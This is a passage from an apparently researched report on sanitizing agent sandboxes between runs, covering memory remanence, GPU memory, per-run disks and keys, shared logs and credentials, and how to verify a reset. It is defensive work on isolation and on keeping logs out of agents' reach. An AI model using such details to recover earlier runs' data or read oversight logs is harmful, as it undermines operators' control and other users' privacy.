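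When the engineers cut the shutdown short, the wiping never started. In all three configurations they tried, about 90% of the memory was nonzero and they recovered the disk keys. The test used an emulated computer, whose memory can't decay, so it resembles a crash or forced reset more than a loss of power. Kicksecure announced improvements after the test, so a newer version may do better, but any program that runs only during an orderly shutdown will have this weakness. An operator may particularly want to remove the traces of a run that crashes the machine.

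Clearing memory when the machine starts doesn't depend on how the previous session ended. 3mdeb suggests doing it in the firmware, before any other software loads. Most of the published evidence is incidental and comes from the failed attempts to measure remanence on servers. Nobody timed the clearing in those tests, so it's unclear how long it would take on a machine with a terabyte of memory. Clearing at startup also does nothing when an operator replaces only a container or virtual machine without restarting the physical machine.

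A power cycle with a two-minute wait emptied all twelve modules in 3mdeb's earlier tests. Main memory loses its contents if the chips actually lose power, though Hatfield is right that switching a device off doesn't sanitize a drive. If a platform ran 3 million sandboxes a day, as DeepSeek's does, and gave each one its own machine, a two-minute wait for each would total 6 million minutes a day, equivalent to keeping more than 4,000 machines idle around the clock. In practice many sandboxes share a machine, so a power cycle for one would interrupt the others. Power cycling makes more sense as an occasional measure, such as before a machine moves from one project to another.

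Memory encryption gives a similar result without the wait. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, and a restart replaces the key. But the processor decrypts the data for any software allowed to read that memory, so encryption doesn't separate two runs unless the machine restarts between them.

Some processors protect each virtual machine separately. Wang and Oswald list AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, and review published attacks on systems including AMD's. The evidence that machines use fresh keys at each restart comes mainly from providers such as AWS describing their own machines. An outside test for one virtual machine's data in the next would be more convincing.

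### Clearing GPU memory

GPU memory needs to be cleared separately, and manufacturers' fixes don't always do this, because some are optional and some cover only part of the memory.

The amount of memory to clear has also grown, from 16 gigabytes on NVIDIA's P100 data-center GPU in 2016 to 80 on the H100 in 2022, according to Wang and Oswald's comparison. In the older tests, clearing took longer on GPUs with more global memory, but newer GPUs also write much faster, so those times don't apply to them.

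NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100 generation, also encrypts memory. An operator who doesn't use it could give each run a whole GPU and clear all of the GPU's memory afterward. None of the studies covered here repeats the 2014 reset tests on current data-center GPUs.

### New disks and keys for a single run

The simplest way to prevent a run from recovering files deleted in earlier runs is to give each run a new virtual disk made from a trusted image. Reads from the new disk should return only the image's contents or zeros, even if the physical drive still holds old data.

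DigitalOcean eventually made unwritten blocks read as zero, which avoids most of the work of overwriting a disk for every run. The disk image can still carry residue, because every new disk copies whatever the image's builder left in it.

Encrypting the disk with a key used for only one run adds a second layer of protection. The operator creates the key before the run writes anything and destroys it afterward, so the old data is unreadable even if the storage system later returns the wrong blocks. AWS does this for the local drives of its virtual machines.

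Newer drives can erase data on just part of a disk. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization*, describes two designs for this but no tests of finished products. In the first, Key Per I/O, each write command can use a different encryption key. A separate key server stores the keys, and the drive loses its copies when the power goes off. In the second, which standards groups were still working on in 2024, a drive shared by several virtual machines could erase one machine's data while the others kept reading and writing, even if their data were mixed together on the same chips.

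Suhler also notes that with Key Per I/O, it is difficult to prove that all copies of a key are gone. In 3mdeb's memory test, for example, the keys to an encrypted disk survived the interrupted shutdown. An operator who destroys the stored key but leaves a copy in memory hasn't finished the erase. Reading that copy would require control of the whole machine, so the risk is small for an ordinary container and larger for an agent that controls a physical server.

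### Shared logs, caches and credentials

None of the measures described so far removes an intact file that the next run is allowed to open. Encryption doesn't help either, because the system decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it. The operator has to find every place the two runs share, then decide whether to delete it, restore it to its starting state or withhold it from the next run.

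Operators need logs to investigate a run after it ends, so they should keep the logs in storage that agents can't read. Caches are easier to discard, but rebuilding them takes time. For example, if two runs share a cache of downloaded software, the second can find out which packages the first one used. Deleting the cache means downloading everything again. Giving each run a private copy of a fixed cache avoids this but uses some disk space.

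The operator has to revoke a password or access token at the service that issued it, because a copy elsewhere would still work after the one in the sandbox is deleted. Accounts that an agent opened on an outside website also have to be closed at that website.

Casheekar and Tangirala ran the best published test of such a reset, a scripted replay in which a verified reset prevented all interference between 200 pairs of runs. The test involved only one small service and a known value. A real sandbox may have dozens of places that runs share, and the reset covers only those on the operator's list. Hatfield similarly notes that destroying any data requires locating every copy, including backups, file images and temporary files.

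### Traces and the practices that remove them

The access level in this table is the lowest at which a later run could plausibly read the trace if the operator did nothing about it.

| Trace | Access level needed | Practice that removes it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, project history and files in shared folders | Ordinary code | Restore, withhold or delete them before the next run | Strong that agents use them; one scripted test of a reset |
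| Accounts and credentials on outside services | Ordinary code with network access | Revoke them at the service and remove the accounts | One detailed incident; no test of the remedy |
| Prompts kept by the software that runs a model | Text only, if the software has a fault | Separate or clear the cache; restart the server program | One small test of a restart; no measured leak between tenants |
| Main memory freed by a program | Direct device access to the whole machine | Zero it on release | Strong for the mechanism; old measurements of how long data lasts |
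| Main memory after a warm reboot | Administrator of a virtual machine, for that machine's own memory | Replace the virtual machine and zero its memory; on a physical machine, clear memory in firmware | Good that data survives; mostly incidental for the remedies |
| Main memory after a power cut | Physical access | Wait two minutes without power, or encrypt memory with a new key at each start | Good for the wait, from twelve modules; providers' reports for encryption |
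| GPU global memory | Ordinary code, on affected products | Install the maker's fix and zero the memory between runs | Strong on older cards; little independent testing of current ones |
| GPU local memory and registers | Ordinary code, on affected products | Turn on the maker's clearing mode, or don't share the GPU | Strong that some products leaked; makers' reports for the fixes |
| Deleted files on a reused virtual disk | Administrator of a virtual machine | New virtual disk, or a disk key for one run only | Strong, from several cloud failures and their repair |
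| Deleted files on a physical drive | Direct device access | Overwrite every address once, or use an erase command and check the result | Strong |
| Stale pages in a flash drive | Physical access | Block erase or cryptographic erase of the whole drive | Strong that pages remain; public tests of erasure are mostly from 2011 |
| Memory on a rented FPGA board | Direct device access | Overwrite it when the user leaves | One study of the leak |
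| Wear in FPGA wiring | Direct device access | Move or invert long-lived secrets; rest the board | One study of the leak; remedies untested |

Most traces that a program can read with ordinary code are easy to remove, but it is hard to remember to remove them everywhere. More demanding measures, such as purging a whole drive, mostly protect against people with laboratory equipment. An operator with limited time should therefore start with shared files and credentials, then move on to virtual disks and GPUs.

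### Checking that a reset worked

The NIST draft distinguishes verification, which establishes whether the sanitization technique finished without errors, from validation, which establishes whether the technique was good enough for the data in question. An overwrite can finish without errors and still fail validation, for example if the data was highly sensitive and was stored on a flash drive with a lot of spare capacity.

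Recommendations differ on how much to check after erasing a drive. Under the draft, checking the completion status and any reported errors is enough unless the organization requires reading back samples of the drive. Hatfield typically recommends reading back everything after a clear or purge, because a drive can report success without erasing the data, as Wei and colleagues found with one drive in 2011. For an operator between runs, Hatfield's advice seems better, at least whenever the reset procedure or the hardware changes, because the effort of reading a disk back is small compared with the harm of handing over one that still holds data.

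A sample can easily miss a small leftover. If a share *f* of the blocks still holds old data and the operator reads *n* blocks at random, the chance of missing all of it is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the disk were left unerased, 300 samples would miss it only about 5% of the time. But a 1-megabyte log is a millionth of a 1-terabyte disk, and 300 samples would miss it 99.97% of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal that an erase command did nothing, but it is very unlikely to reveal that the command skipped one small file.

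Reading back the entire drive to check that it was erased has limits too. Drives store error-detecting codes with the data, and a block erase or cryptographic erase can leave codes that no longer match. Reads then fail until new data is written. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023) reports that some drives work around this by returning made-up data without reading the chips. If a drive reads as all zeros, the zeros may therefore come from its firmware rather than its chips.

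By 2024, the NVMe standards group had approved a workaround for this, in which the drive enters a special state after an erase and returns what is on its chips despite the errors. The same spot may return different data on each read, because makers don't want repeated reads to reveal how reliable their chips are. A tester can still look for recognizable old data but can't expect the drive to look blank.

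Made-up zeros are less of a problem for sandboxes than for discarded drives, because a later run would get the same zeros as the tester if both use the same interface and the firmware's behavior doesn't change. The tester should therefore have at least as much access as the next agent will have. A search from inside a container is weak evidence if that agent will have administrator access in a virtual machine.

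Sanitization is harder to verify when the data is encrypted, because reading the drive can't show that every copy of the key is gone. Standard compliance tests don't show this either. Meijer and van Gastel point out that these tests only check how a drive responds to a series of commands and don't reveal weaknesses in its design. In 2024 Suhler reported that the IEEE group behind the sanitization standard was considering a certification program to confirm that devices sanitize data correctly.

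An operator can test the whole reset by placing a unique random marker in each kind of storage the run can write to, then searching for the markers afterward. This catches mistakes that a drive's status report can't, such as a forgotten shared folder. It will miss copies that a program has compressed or encrypted, and any location where nobody thought to put a marker. The search should start only after unfinished jobs have ended.

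The test needs to include resets that go wrong. 3mdeb's memory-wiping result would have looked reassuring if the engineers had tried only orderly restarts. Crashed runs, full disks and timeouts are routine on a large platform, and cleanup code is least likely to run in those cases. If a reset doesn't finish, the safest response is to keep the machine out of use until the operator has cleared and checked it again.
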